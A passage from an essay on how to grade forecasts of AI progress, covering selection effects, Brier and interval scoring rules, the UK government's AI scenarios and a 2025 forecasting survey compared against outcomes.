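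The successes of "What 2026 Looks Like" are good evidence of Kokotajlo's skill, but they would be stronger evidence if people had singled him out beforehand. Readers remember the post because it did well. Suppose 1,000 people each write a detailed five-year forecast. Fifty are skilled and have a 30% chance of getting it broadly right, and the other 950 have a 5% chance. About 15 skilled writers and 48 ordinary ones will succeed, so someone who later picks one of the successes at random has about a 24% chance of finding a skilled forecaster. That is nearly five times the 5% chance of finding one among all 1,000, but the writer is still more likely to be an ordinary one who got lucky.

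The figures are invented, and Kokotajlo's real case is stronger than a single passing grade because he made many separate predictions before most other people did. The grading of *AI 2027* doesn't have this problem, because thousands of people had read it before anyone knew how accurate it would be, so its misses are as easy to find as its hits.

### Grading probabilities

A pace multiplier grades a story. People who give probabilities can use a stricter method called a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score, by which the Good Judgment Project graded its forecasters, is one of these. For a question with several possible answers, it adds up the squared gaps between each probability and the outcome:

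$$\text{score} = \sum_i (p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the forecaster assigned to answer $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if that answer came true and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and they range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete confidence in a wrong answer.

Suppose there are five scenarios, and exactly one of them will happen. A forecaster who gives each of them 20% always earns

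$$0.8^2 + 4 \times 0.2^2 = 0.80,$$

whichever comes true. Another forecaster gives 60% to a favourite and 10% to each of the others. If the favourite comes true, she earns

$$0.4^2 + 4 \times 0.1^2 = 0.20.$$

If it doesn't, she earns

$$0.6^2 + 0.9^2 + 3 \times 0.1^2 = 1.20.$$

If the favourite's true chance of happening is $q$, her average score is $0.20q + 1.20(1 - q) = 1.20 - q$. This beats 0.80 only if $q$ is more than 40%. So picking a favourite improves her average score when she has good reason for it and worsens it otherwise.

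She also can't improve her score by exaggerating. If she thinks the favourite has a 50% chance and the others 12.5% each, reporting those numbers gives her an average score of 0.6875, while reporting 60% for the favourite gives her a worse score of 0.70. A rule that awarded points equal to the probability given to whatever happened would be improper, because it would reward exaggeration. Under that rule she would expect about 0.31 points for an honest answer and 0.50 for claiming to be certain of the favourite.

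Nobody can grade the British scenarios this way. They have no probabilities to use for $p_i$, and because they aren't mutually exclusive, there is no agreed way to decide which one gets the 1. A reader could assign 20% to each, but if none of the five came true, every $o_i$ would be 0 and the score would be 5 × 0.2² = 0.20, much better than if one of them had come true. To avoid this, the set would need a sixth option, "none of these", with its own probability.

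A single story without a probability can't be graded like this either, but some of the claims around *AI 2027* can. The team gave a 25–40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. A yes-or-no forecast can be scored by squaring the gap between the probability of "yes" and the outcome, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, so lower scores are better. If the coder doesn't arrive in time, a forecast of 25% scores 0.06 and one of 40% scores 0.16. If it does, they score 0.56 and 0.36. One result like this is weak evidence of anyone's skill, so forecasters need to be scored on many questions before their averages are informative.

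### Did events stay inside the British range?

A scenario set without probabilities can still be tested, though less strictly. It is meant to cover the plausible futures, so events shouldn't fall outside it. The Government Office for Science wrote its first set in 2023 and its second in 2026, which makes it possible to check whether the first set covered what happened in those three years.

AI capabilities stayed within the scenarios' range but passed its lower end. In the most modest scenario of 2023, "AI Disappoints", AI in 2030 has only just moved beyond the generative tools of 2023, and investors are looking for the next big thing. By February 2026, METR's estimate of the length of coding tasks AI can complete had already reached about 12 hours, and the office has since raised the lower end of its range.

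The first set of scenarios also covered what happened with access to AI. In one, called "AI Wild West", many different groups, including authoritarian states, run moderately capable systems. DeepSeek's cheap model and China's lead in models that anyone can download fall well within the set's range, which included both widely spread AI and AI in a few hands.

The set did worse on jobs, because the office didn't separate job losses from AI adoption until 2026. Before then, the set had no clear place for a future in which nearly everybody uses AI at work and few lose their jobs. Observers can't tell whether events fall within a set's range on a question its writers never considered separately.

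Overall, the first set passes, but the test was easy. The scenarios ranged from AI that disappoints to AI that people struggle to control, and an outcome outside that range by 2026 would have been very surprising. Passing therefore doesn't show whether the writers understood AI well or just chose a very wide range.

Forecasters solve this by penalising wide ranges. One proper scoring rule for a range that should contain the truth 80% of the time adds the width of the range to ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside it. Lower scores are again better. Suppose a company's revenue turns out to be $30 billion. A forecaster who gave a range of $10–25 billion scores 15 + 50 = 65, one who gave $5–40 billion scores 35, and one who played safe with $0–200 billion scores 200. The British office's scenarios could be scored the same way if it said how likely it thinks the outcome is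 to fall between its extremes, at least for factors it can measure in numbers.

### A survey that people could grade

Near the end of 2024 the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked people to forecast what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, analysed the answers from 421 people. Most were fairly junior, and the group was far from representative of the public. Half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But the questions had dates, thresholds and named sources, so the forecasts could be checked a year later.

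| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, professional hacking puzzles | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, basic computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
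| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The median forecaster was close on most of the benchmarks, underestimated revenue by almost half, and expected more public concern than there was. Some forecasters underestimated hacking scores because they thought companies would be reluctant to report high ones. On revenue, the survey gave forecasters an out-of-date starting figure, and many assumed that sales would double or triple in a year, when they grew nearly fivefold from the correct figure. *AI 2027* did better, predicting $18 billion for the leading company alone, but it came out in April 2025, when several more months of data were available.

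The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its own risk ratings during the year. The median answers were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for AI acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The median forecasts have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49, where lower is better. Their average of 0.26 is no better than the 0.25 that someone would have scored by answering 50% each time, though three questions are far too few to show much. A fourth question, on persuasion, could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April.

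Such questions can show who forecast 2025 well, but they are much weaker evidence of who is right on AGI. Respondents who expected machines to outdo people at every job by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected it later, and the later group's slight advantage could easily be chance. The two groups did differ on some benchmarks, such as FrontierMath, where the people with earlier dates forecast higher scores. But much of the disagreement among experts is over what a high score means. Lifland and Ege Erdil, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and expects AGI to take decades, differ mainly over how much progress on benchmarks brings machines closer to doing people's jobs.
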